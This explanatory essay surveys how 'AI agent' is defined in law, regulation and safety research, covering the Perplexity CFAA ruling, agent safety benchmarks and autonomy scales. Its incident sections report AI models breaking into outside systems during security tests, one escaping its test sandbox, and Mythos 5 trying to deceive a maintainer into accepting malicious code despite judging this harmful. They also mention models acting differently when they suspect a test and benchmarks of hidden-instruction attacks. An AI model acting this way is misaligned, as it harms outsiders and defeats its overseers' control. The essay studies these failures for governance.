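*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information. The airline argued that the chatbot was effectively a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the argument "remarkable", rejected it and held the airline responsible.

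The same question arose in July 2026, when AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during security tests. In *Ninth Circuit*, an article for the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) objects to the common description of these systems as "rogue", because they were pursuing goals that people had given them. In November the State of California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Blaming an agent may therefore help companies in public debate, but there is little sign so far that it protects them in court.

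### "Agentic AI" as a way of delivering software

Benthall and Clark think businesses currently use "agentic AI" to mean a way of delivering software. They compare it to software as a service, in which customers pay to use a program over the internet instead of installing a copy. In their "realist" definition, agentic AI is a product that takes several connected steps in a company's business processes and is meant to replace employees or greatly increase what they can do.

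Under this definition, whether a system counts as agentic AI depends on where it works. Benthall and Clark imagine a robot that explores the deep sea alone and collects unknown forms of life. It would act independently in a very difficult environment, but it wouldn't be agentic AI in the business sense, because it isn't part of a company's dealings with its staff, customers and suppliers.

Their definition doesn't require a language model either. They expect many products to switch from large models to smaller, more predictable ones once customers can specify exactly what they want. Customers have a reason to want predictability, because a four-step task succeeds only about 66% of the time if each step succeeds 90% of the time. A product could therefore still be called "agentic AI" without a language model, which OpenAI, Anthropic and LangChain all treat as essential.

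This account explains why companies sell so many fixed workflows as agents, since a workflow that processes insurance claims meets the realist definition. Benthall and Clark conclude that buyers need better testing and governance, and they have a commercial interest in that conclusion because both work for Monitaur, which sells AI governance software. But their description of the market doesn't depend on that conclusion.

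The definition is a much weaker guide to risk. An assistant like OpenClaw, running on a home computer, would fall outside it even if it could send email and run code. The same program might qualify if an insurer installed it in its claims department.

### Osmond and Jego's survey

In March 2026, Osmond and Jego compared eleven official and commercial descriptions of agentic AI with the documentation of six developers (Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta). They concluded that all eleven misdescribe the technology.

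Of the eleven sources in the survey, only the EU AI Act is binding legislation. Most of the others are guidance or principles from governments, regulators and international bodies. The survey also includes an academic working paper about AI systems that obey treaties and a Bank of Singapore press release, and a bank's exaggerations about its own product aren't evidence that legal frameworks are inaccurate.

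Osmond and Jego used the developers' documentation to write a definition for regulators to adopt. Under this definition, an agentic AI system pursues defined goals by perceiving its context and planning and carrying out several steps. It does this through "tools, external systems, and other agents", with little human intervention once someone has set the objectives. It also adapts to human feedback and operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails".

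The last condition is a serious mistake. Read literally, the definition would exclude a system that ignored its instructions and deleted a database, so a law that used it might not cover the cases that most need covering. Guardrails are better treated as a legal duty than as part of the definition.

Osmond and Jego most often object to anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to software. They criticize New South Wales for saying that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide", and the European Commission for saying that agentic systems make "judgment calls". They argue that a language model only predicts text, and that regulators should concentrate on things they can inspect, such as permissions, standing instructions and the code that runs the loop. Their advice about what to inspect is sensible, but their own definition also contains "perceiving" and "planning". Such words do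 little harm if a tester can check for the abilities they describe, and an agent would be hard to define without any of them.

The charge also leads Osmond and Jego to misread the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. The ICO warns about the purposes of an agentic system "being too wide" and about a system "being given access" to more personal data than it needs. Osmond and Jego take this as a fear that the AI will broaden its own purpose. A more natural reading is that people may set the purpose too broadly and grant too much access. Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine this kind of decision.

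They reply to such fears that an agent is "strictly bound" by its standing instructions and the tools it can use. Yet they criticise the paper on treaties for relying on a model to police its own tool calls, which they say is prompt engineering and not a real constraint. That criticism is right, and it undermines their reply, because standing instructions are also prompts. Limits in software can fail too. Techdirt reports that OpenAI's system escaped its test environment in July by finding a previously unknown security flaw.

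Osmond and Jego also accuse the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the European Commission of confusing agentic AI with multi-agent systems. Both bodies use "agentic AI" only for a group of agents coordinated by central software. Osmond and Jego reply that a single model using tools in a loop can do just as much damage as such a group, and that several models that only exchange messages may do very little.

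Osmond and Jego are right about the risk, but the EDPS may only have worded this awkwardly. It calls a single system an "AI agent" and a coordinated group "agentic AI", so it has a name for both. The practical problem arises when a rule covers only "agentic AI". Osmond and Jego's own definition could have a similar problem, since "tools, external systems, and other agents" could mean that a system needs all three.

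Osmond and Jego also criticise the EU AI Act for dividing responsibility between a "provider" and a "deployer". They say the Act doesn't make clear who is responsible when a company takes somebody else's freely available model, adds a loop and connects it to a live database. At one point they describe the provider as the creator of the underlying model. But the Act treats models and systems separately. A company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider, even if another company trained the model. This example is therefore easier than they suggest, though difficult cases remain, particularly when a customer changes a finished product.

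Some of their sources were already out of date. For Singapore, they used a general AI framework from 2020, written before language models could run tools in a loop, although Singapore had published a framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026. They also relied on NIST's 2023 risk framework and didn't discuss NIST's 2026 request for information on agent security.

### What the official texts require

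Singapore's new framework is more careful than the one Osmond and Jego criticised. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes the new framework's statement that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent". The framework then lists features that agents usually have: some independent planning, and actions over several steps towards a goal set by a user. Its examples of actions are creating files and searching the web. Since a web search counts as an action, an agent need not leave a lasting change.

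In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose definition of AI many governments have copied, published a paper on how researchers use the terms "AI agent" and "agentic AI". The paper has no legal force. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026) quotes its conclusion that AI agents perceive and act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs. Agentic AI, according to the paper, generally consists of several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods.

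The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines an AI agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals". This is roughly Russell and Norvig's textbook definition with a goal added. A thermostat arguably meets the ISO/IEC definition.

The EU AI Act doesn't define "agent". Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. A language model that answers a single question and an assistant that runs for months are both AI systems under the Act, which bases their obligations mostly on what people use them for.

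| Text | Term | Is memory required? | Must the system work out its own steps? | What counts as acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI system | No | No | Producing outputs that can influence an environment |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI agent | No | No | Taking actions to achieve goals |
| Singapore, 2026 | AI agent | No | Usually, to some degree | Steps such as creating a file or searching the web |
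| OECD, 2026 | AI agent | No | To some degree | Acting on the environment, with tools as needed |

Bent and Foster both require an agent to have memory, but none of these texts does. The EDPS and New South Wales mention memory, but official definitions more commonly require a goal and some independence in acting. NIST's request includes a condition about persistent changes, which makes it stricter on effect than any text in the table.

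### California tries to write a statute

SB 1106, a bill before the California legislature in 2026, would define agentic AI by ability. As amended in June, it covered "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose behaviour is partly random, if the system could do three things:

- pursue abstract objectives or objectives with several steps by breaking tasks down or delegating them as it goes;
- carry out actions, run code, use outside tools, make purchases or open accounts that require a login;
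- reach outside its own or its user's network or "shell", the program that passes commands to the operating system.

In its analysis for a hearing on 1 July, the committee wrote that a lasting definition should focus on what a system does instead of how it does it. The committee called the bill's wording "neither simple nor broad" and proposed replacing it.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supported the bill on the condition that the legislature amend it, explained several of the problems. The word "stochastic" describes today's language models but would exempt a predictable system that was just as dangerous. A developer might try to avoid the law by setting a language model to always choose its most probable next word. Because the bill required all three abilities, it would also miss a system that could delete the company's records but couldn't reach outside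 the company's network.

The Center's own proposal required only one of the abilities it listed, but it began by requiring "multiple coordinated AI agents". Read literally, that requirement excludes a single agent with access to a bank account, the mistake Osmond and Jego had warned about three months earlier.

The committee's analysis suggested covering any system made of "one or more agents" that can split up a task, adjust when circumstances change, and choose or carry out actions in pursuit of a complex goal. But this wording leaves "agent" undefined, so a court might have to decide what an agent is before deciding whether a system is agentic.

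### Electronic agents and the agents of agency law

American law has defined software agents by their capabilities since 1999. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual".

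The definition doesn't require a goal, memory or any choice of steps. The fixed invoice workflow is an electronic agent under this law because it schedules payments without a person checking them, although Anthropic and Foster would say it isn't an agent. If the accountant had to approve every payment, the workflow might not qualify as an electronic agent for the payment step.

The definition can be this broad because the drafters only wanted to make sure that a contract was valid even if computers had made it and nobody had read the terms. Whether the program was clever didn't matter for that purpose. In their official comments, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it, and say that person is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition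 accordingly.

The agent of ordinary agency law is a person. This agent has authority to create legal relations between someone else, the principal, and third parties. Blycha and colleagues describe three ways in which that authority can arise:

- The principal may grant it expressly.
- It may follow from the circumstances, such as the agent's job.
- The principal may lead a third party to believe that the agent has it, and the third party may reasonably rely on that belief.

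An agent in the legal sense must be a legal person, which can be a company, but no legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person. A program that a customer authorises to buy a ticket is therefore not her legal agent. The purchase can still commit her to paying, because the law treats it as her own act, done with a tool.

The two meanings can also apply separately to a software product and the company that sells it. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let the plaintiff pursue a claim that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent.

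Blycha and colleagues argue that existing law can't reliably connect an AI agent's actions to a responsible person, particularly when agents from several companies deal with one another at high speed. They propose a register that would tie each AI agent to a legal person. They are promoting their own design, and the Air Canada case was simple enough to decide without a register. Their argument is stronger when nobody can tell whose agent acted or what its owner had authorised.

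### Who "accesses" a website when an AI tool does the work?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses certain computers without authorization. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit had to decide who "whoever" was when an AI tool visited an online shop for a customer. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the law applies to such tools.

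The tool was the Assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains how it worked:

1. A user asked the Assistant to do something on Amazon's website, such as find a product.
2. The Assistant took screenshots of the user's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analysed the screenshots and sent back instructions for navigating the site.
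4. The user's browser carried out the instructions and communicated with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't welcome, and Perplexity had declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off the site while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the district court thought Amazon's refusal was decisive even if customers had let the Assistant use their accounts.

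At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested, as a comparison, that the user might be handing Perplexity a key that Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

The court cancelled the order on 4 August. It reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. It concluded that the user was the person who had gained access with that tool, because the user's browser had contacted Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an AI-assisted browser.

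Amazon could cite an earlier case in which the same court held a company, Power Ventures, liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. But there the court focused on whether Power Ventures had permission, and largely assumed that it had accessed Facebook's computers. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief against Amazon's interpretation, welcomed the August ruling as legally and technically correct.

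On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, as Yona reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned only the temporary order, so it found that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim but did not decide the case.

The ruling doesn't conflict with definitions based on ability. The Assistant may well be an agent under Foster's definition if it decides for itself how to navigate a website and has enough memory. The court didn't need to decide whether it meets that definition, because a system can have every ability on Foster's list without being a person.

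The legal question also depends on more than what the system can do. If Perplexity ran the same Assistant in a browser on its own servers, it could find the same products and place the same orders, but Perplexity's computers would now be contacting Amazon's, and a court might well decide that Perplexity had gained access. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and Ropes & Gray warns developers that a different design or a more autonomous system could lead to a different result.

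The person responsible is harder to identify when no user asked for the action. Masnick compares the ruling with the case of Robert Morris, whose self-spreading program disabled parts of the internet in 1988. The program wasn't a person, but Morris had written and released it, so a court could convict him. In the July 2026 break-ins, people had set the goals, but nobody had decided to enter those particular computers. Masnick reports a general view that the hacking law is unlikely to apply, partly because it requires intent.

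Both companies favoured descriptions of their products that placed responsibility elsewhere. Air Canada had wanted its chatbot to count as a separate entity, which would have made the chatbot responsible. The court called Perplexity's product a tool, which was useful to Perplexity because it placed responsibility with users.

The Ninth Circuit left websites free to restrict AI tools through their terms of service, which makes the wording of those terms more important. A program might check an airline's website every hour for seats that travellers can buy with points and email its user a list. It isn't an agent under Anthropic's definition, because a programmer fixed its steps, but it probably is an electronic agent under the 1999 law, because it acts without anyone reviewing each request. If the airline's terms ban "AI agents" without defining them, the program's user has to guess which meaning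 applies.

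## How does inconsistent use of the term complicate safety analysis?

Two safety researchers can use "agent" for systems with very different abilities, and their results may look comparable when they aren't. The inconsistency can affect tests, explanations of failures, statistics, and what rule-makers and users assume about a product. Researchers have documented confusion in several of these areas, but they have rarely shown that the word itself causes it.

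### Forty benchmarks for "agent safety"

In May 2026, Li and colleagues compared 40 benchmarks for the safety of AI agents, published between April 2023 and March 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. They included only benchmarks that tested language-model systems able to use tools, run code or interact with an environment. Each benchmark also had to measure safety explicitly and give enough detail for others to repeat the test.

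Li and colleagues define an agent as a language model with ways to take in information, ways to act, and memory that keeps state across interactions. Few of the benchmarks test such a system:

| What the tested system can use | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Text only | 1 |
| A fixed set of tools | 26 |
| A broad set of tools, such as the ability to run code | 7 |
| Planning over several steps, with state that persists across interactions | 6 |

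Because the term "agent" is used inconsistently, someone who reads that a model did well on an "agent safety" benchmark can't tell whether the tested system could remember anything or run its own code. These details can change the result a great deal. In one study of covert scheming by AI systems, removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%.

A restricted test can also miss a danger completely. When a long task fills the context window, the software shortens the earlier text and may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues report that this has already led agents in real use to take destructive actions against their users' instructions, but none of the 40 benchmarks tests for it.

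### Do the benchmarks agree?

Li and colleagues then compared the scores of twelve models on four of the benchmarks:

- AgentHarm: the user asks for something harmful (50 tasks).
- AgentDojo: an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, such as emails or banking records (up to 250 cases).
- InjecAgent: an attacker hides instructions in the results of tool calls (50 cases).
- ODCV-Bench: the system can meet a performance target by breaking ethical or legal rules (40 scenarios, each in two versions).

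They ran the first three themselves and took the ODCV-Bench scores from its published results. To measure how far the four rankings agreed, they used a statistic called Kendall's *W*. Suppose *m* benchmarks each rank *n* models. Add up each model's ranks, and let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

If two benchmarks rank three models in the same order, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, so *S* = 8 and *W* = 1. If the second order is the reverse of the first, every total is 4 and *W* = 0.

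For the eleven models with complete results, *W* was 0.10, with *p* = 0.94. In other words, rankings with no connection to one another would show at least this much agreement about 94% of the time. Some individual models changed places dramatically. Higher scores are less safe:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
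| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the eleven models with an AgentHarm score and the least safe of all twelve on ODCV-Bench, but the safest on AgentDojo.

The figure of 0.10 needs some care because InjecAgent barely ranks the eleven models. Ten of them resisted every attack, and Grok failed a single case. The published, rounded scores also give a *W* closer to 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. Both values are below 0.25, the average for four unrelated rankings, so the conclusion stands. It also stands without InjecAgent, since the other three benchmarks give about 0.19, below the 0.33 expected by chance.

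The AgentDojo scores are more worrying. Three leading models fell for essentially every attack on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test resistance to hidden instructions. Li and colleagues interpret this as a real weakness in capable models that follow whatever instructions they read. They note that the models rank in a similar order in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces. But a scoring fault common to all the workplaces would produce the same consistency, so the test is worth repeating independently.

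Even if every score is right, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "agent". None of the four benchmarks gives the tested system lasting memory, and three provide a fixed set of tools. They differ mostly in the kind of danger they present. A model may refuse to help a criminal and still follow an instruction hidden in an email, so the benchmarks can disagree even if they are all sound. It would be a mistake to present any one of them as a measure of how safe a model is "as an agent".

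Baek and colleagues found that studies of attacks on agents define and measure success differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Most of the attacks they reviewed had been tried only on single agents, not groups.

### Is the risk in the model, the software or the permissions?

Suppose an invoice system pays a false invoice. An analyst could blame the language model for misreading it, the surrounding software for not checking the bank account, or the company for allowing large payments without approval. If the analyst reports only that "the agent" made the mistake, readers can't tell which of these needs fixing.

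*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes that researchers always report results for a whole configured system:

*S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*).

*M* is the model and *H* is the harness, which includes the prompts, memory, tools, passwords and approval steps. *E* is the environment. *U* is the user or institution that sets the objective and delegates authority. People who are affected but authorised nothing, such as a supplier who doesn't get paid, are not part of *U*.

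According to the paper, people call a system "more agentic" after any of at least four different changes. The company might give the invoice system a better model, add software that retries failed steps, let it run for a month instead of handling one invoice, or connect it to a real bank account instead of a test copy. The better model could make fewer mistakes, while the bank connection makes every remaining mistake more expensive. A safety analyst who hears only that the system has become more agentic can't tell whether to expect more harm or less.

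Permissions can also outlast memory. An invoice program with access to the bank can still make a payment next month even if its memory is erased every night. Once that access expires, the program can't pay anybody, even if it has kept a record of every supplier. The paper therefore treats lasting authority as a separate kind of persistence that needs its own expiry dates and spending limits.

### The AI Security Institute's July test

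An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how hard it can be to assign a failure to one part of a system. In July 2026, AISI set seven models a security challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, systems in ten of the runs took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. In the most serious case, one tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

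AISI had deliberately given the systems internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. Both choices were common practice in such tests, and together they let the systems reach outsiders without breaking out of their test environment. AISI had never meant to authorise that contact.

AISI names several contributing causes. They can be sorted by the four parts of a configured system, though the sorting here is an inference:

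| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Model | It kept looking for ways to finish the task, including deception |
| Harness | The misuse filters were off, no monitor was watching the runs for this behaviour, and some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution |
| Environment | The internet connection led to real people |
| Delegator | AISI gave no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone |

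Removing the internet connection would have protected outsiders whichever model AISI was testing, but the model also mattered. Seventeen of the 19 unauthorised actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and some happened in runs with correct prompts. In October, AISI (2026) described alignment failures, in which a model does not reliably act as intended or respect its limits, as a contributing cause. It also said that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

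In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, the technical study behind that account, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious case with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the internet. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they gave it the same information and asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in three of 25 samples.

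Mythos 5 had the same weights in both conditions, but an evaluator who only put questions to it would have been reassured, while one who gave it tools and a difficult task would not. It is therefore risky to say that "the model" is safe without specifying the conditions of the test.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked when their own answers indicated that attacking would cause harm. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often identified the scenario as a possible test of its alignment, so its better result may not carry over fully to ordinary use.

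In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue, because a third party's platform had been compromised. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The two explanations are compatible, but the first suggests better barriers around the system, while the second suggests changes to how the company trains its models.

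### How many agents, and how many incidents?

The choice of definition can also change the accident rate calculated from the same set of accidents. Suppose a hypothetical industry has 80 deployed systems that use a language model with tools. In 20 of them the model chooses its own steps, and the other 60 are fixed workflows. Over a year, the first group has eight incidents and the second has one.

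| Systems counted as agents | Deployments | Incidents | Incidents per 100 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that choose their own steps | 20 | 8 | 40 |
| All systems with a model and tools | 80 | 9 | About 11 |

A critic of the industry can use the narrow definition and report an incident rate of 40%, while a vendor can use the broad one and report 11%, and both are correct. The broad definition finds more incidents but a much lower rate, because at least 59 of the 60 systems it adds had no incidents. The 11% figure would badly mislead a buyer who wants a system that chooses its own steps. Both figures would mislead a buyer who wants a fixed workflow, since the rate for those systems was under 2%. If the industry switched from the narrow definition to the broad one between two annual reports, its rate would appear to fall by almost three-quarters.

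Some percentages in the AI Agent Index rose between its two editions mainly because the researchers changed which systems they included.

The number of incidents can be as uncertain as the number of systems. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists the AISI case as a single incident, while AISI counts 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs and explains that most belonged to one sustained line of activity. The number of agents involved depends on what "agent" means. There were two if it means a model (Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol), or ten if it means a separate run of a model, as in AISI's account.

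The rates also vary by model. Such actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports them in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of theirs. The overall rate describes none of these models well, and it would have been different if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

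An incident rate can depend heavily on which records are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found three of them in a scan of about 141,000 records of security tests, or one case for every 47,000 records. It later widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to security, and found no further cases as serious as the four already known. The rate across the wider search was therefore about one in 120 million. The wider search was a sensible way to look for missed cases, but the lower rate is a poor guide to the chance of trouble during a security test.

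### Rules that use the word

A rule that applies to "AI agents" can cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Suppose a hospital bans AI agents from its patient records. Staff might have to give up a program that answers questions about appointments and can't change anything. But a fixed workflow that deletes duplicate records every night could keep running because its supplier calls it automation. A rule that no software may delete a record without approval would address the danger directly.

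Osmond and Jego argue that official definitions lead to rules that are "simultaneously overbroad and underinclusive". One of their examples is the G7's AI principles, which concentrate on the most advanced models. A very advanced model that only writes text can't change a database, but an older, smaller one can if somebody puts it in a loop and lets it edit records.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the example is a weaker criticism of the G7 than it seems. An advanced model can give dangerous advice without any tools, so there are reasons to regulate it that have nothing to do with agents. The evidence is also limited to the wording of the documents. Osmond and Jego don't identify an accident caused by a regulator's definition leaving out a system. The concern that United Airlines' ban might cover harmless search tools is also a prediction about how the airline will apply its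 rule.

### What users expect

Users may misjudge an AI agent even when no rule is involved. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) first reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents. They didn't require the products to act independently, because they wanted to know how companies use the label. The products fell into three overlapping groups: those that operate other software, those that create content such as slides or websites, and those that do research and make recommendations. Some were closer to ordinary recommender systems.

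They then watched 31 people use OpenAI's Operator and Manus, two products that could carry out tasks over several steps. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an AI agent before. Each had an hour to attempt two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development.

The participants generally managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy, and rated both products well. But many were unsure what would happen when they sent an instruction, an uncertainty Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". Some wrote very long first messages because they thought they had only one chance to get the request right. Others asked for only the first step, and the product treated that step as the whole task. Participants could also expect too little. One thought she had to supply the material for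 her slides and was surprised when the product did the research.

The most important misunderstandings for safety concerned supervision. Operator sometimes prompted the user to take control of its browser, sign in to a website and then hand control back. Some people thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, and many didn't notice when Operator was stuck, because it often froze without an error message. People who can't tell when a system needs their help, or what they are supposed to do, will have trouble stopping it from doing damage.

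Lassiter and Bent cite this study as evidence that unclear definitions affect users' expectations and trust, but it doesn't establish that. Every participant used a product of the same general kind, and no group saw it under a different name. A missing error message would confuse people whatever the product was called. The study also didn't include a comparison with a chatbot, and Shome and colleagues are careful not to claim that chatbots are free of these problems.

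A better test of the label's effect would give every participant the same program but randomly describe it as an "agent", an "assistant" or an "automation tool". Researchers could ask participants beforehand what they expected the program to do without permission, then observe how closely they supervised it. If the results differed between the groups, the label would be the cause.

### Can safety analysts manage without the word?

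An analyst can often avoid the dispute over definitions by listing the system's tools, what each tool may change, what the system remembers, who approves its actions and how someone can stop it. An engineer can act on that list without deciding whether the system meets Bent's definition or Foster's. Wooldridge and Jennings took a similar view of terminology in 1995.

The incidents of 2026 support this view. AISI responded to its own incident with tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run, and checks that a task can be solved in the intended way. These measures would make sense even if everybody called Mythos 5 a program. AISI also knew before the test that the internet connection was open. By its own account, it had accepted that risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as newer ones became more capable. A better definition of "agent" would not have prevented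 this error of judgement about a known permission.

The other four cases that Anthropic investigated have an equally plain explanation. People had written in Claude's instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Ambiguity did contribute to the AISI incident, but it was ambiguity about the task and its permitted scope, since nobody had specified what was off limits.

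The documented problems are that safety benchmarks rank the same models differently, that published percentages change when researchers change which systems they include, and that new users misunderstand what agent products are doing. Only the second clearly results from how people define "agent". No accident described here has been traced to a disagreement about the term's meaning. It is plausible that loose wording leaves dangerous systems unregulated, or that the label itself misleads users, but both claims still need evidence.

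The absence of documented harm from inconsistent use of "agent" is weak evidence that the inconsistency is harmless, because investigators don't usually look for this kind of cause. If a hospital left a program out of its safety review because the supplier hadn't called it an agent, investigators might report only that nobody had reviewed the program.

A list of tools and permissions is most useful to someone examining a particular system. An insurer setting a premium for 80 deployments has to decide which belong in the same group, and a legislator has to say which systems a law covers before anyone inspects them. They could use a different word or a narrower category, such as "software that can make payments without approval", but they would still have to decide which systems it includes.

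## Would a graded description serve better than a yes-or-no definition?

An insurer grouping 80 deployments could grade each system instead of deciding whether it is an agent. The grades might record how closely a person supervises the system, how much it can change its environment and how difficult its goals are. Bent finds that recent proposals mostly treat being an agent as a matter of degree, although she keeps a minimum requirement for all agents.

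### Grading several properties at once

Bent's own scheme draws on two papers from 2023. In one, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI graded systems by the complexity of their goals, the complexity of their environment, how well they adapt, and how independently they carry out tasks. In the other, Chan and colleagues listed four characteristics, including directness of impact, that the first AI Agent Index later used.

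A program can execute a task very independently and still have little direct impact, though Bent treats the two as much the same thing. For example, a program might work alone for a week on a report about which suppliers to drop, but nothing would happen to any supplier until a manager read the report and acted on it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, worry that rules without gradations would apply the same standards to very different systems, burdening harmless ones and leaving dangerous ones with too little oversight. They grade each system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

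- Autonomy (A): at A.0 the system can act only as the person in charge dictates. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs that person's input for critical decisions, and at A.5 it works without any oversight.
- Efficacy (E): this combines how much the system can change in its environment with how much that environment matters to people.
- Goal complexity (GC): a system at GC.1 pursues one goal fairly directly, one at GC.3 breaks a goal into parts, and one at GC.5 can also generate its own goals.
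- Generality (G): a system at G.1 has mastered one task, such as a single game, while one at G.5 can do every kind of human cognitive work.

The four grades together make up what they call an agentic profile. They give four examples, including Waymo's driverless car:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
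| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 on this scale but much less general. Neither is simply "more of an agent" than the other.

The efficacy grades come from a grid with three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the system influences the world only through people. In a physical environment, it can move tangible objects. A live payment system fits none of these, because it moves real money without going through a person or moving a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet an E.3 because it works mainly through people but can also operate software directly. An E.3 could therefore describe either an influential adviser or a program with access to a company's database, which is a serious gap in a scheme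 meant for current agents.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades only autonomy, which it defines as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Each of its five levels corresponds to a role for the user. The paper illustrates every level with the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

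| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the tasks, and the user can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
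| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its log or switch it off |

The developer can choose a system's level of autonomy separately from its capabilities, because the model, the tools and the computer are the same at every level. For example, the developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each step, or let a program that can only do arithmetic run unattended all day.

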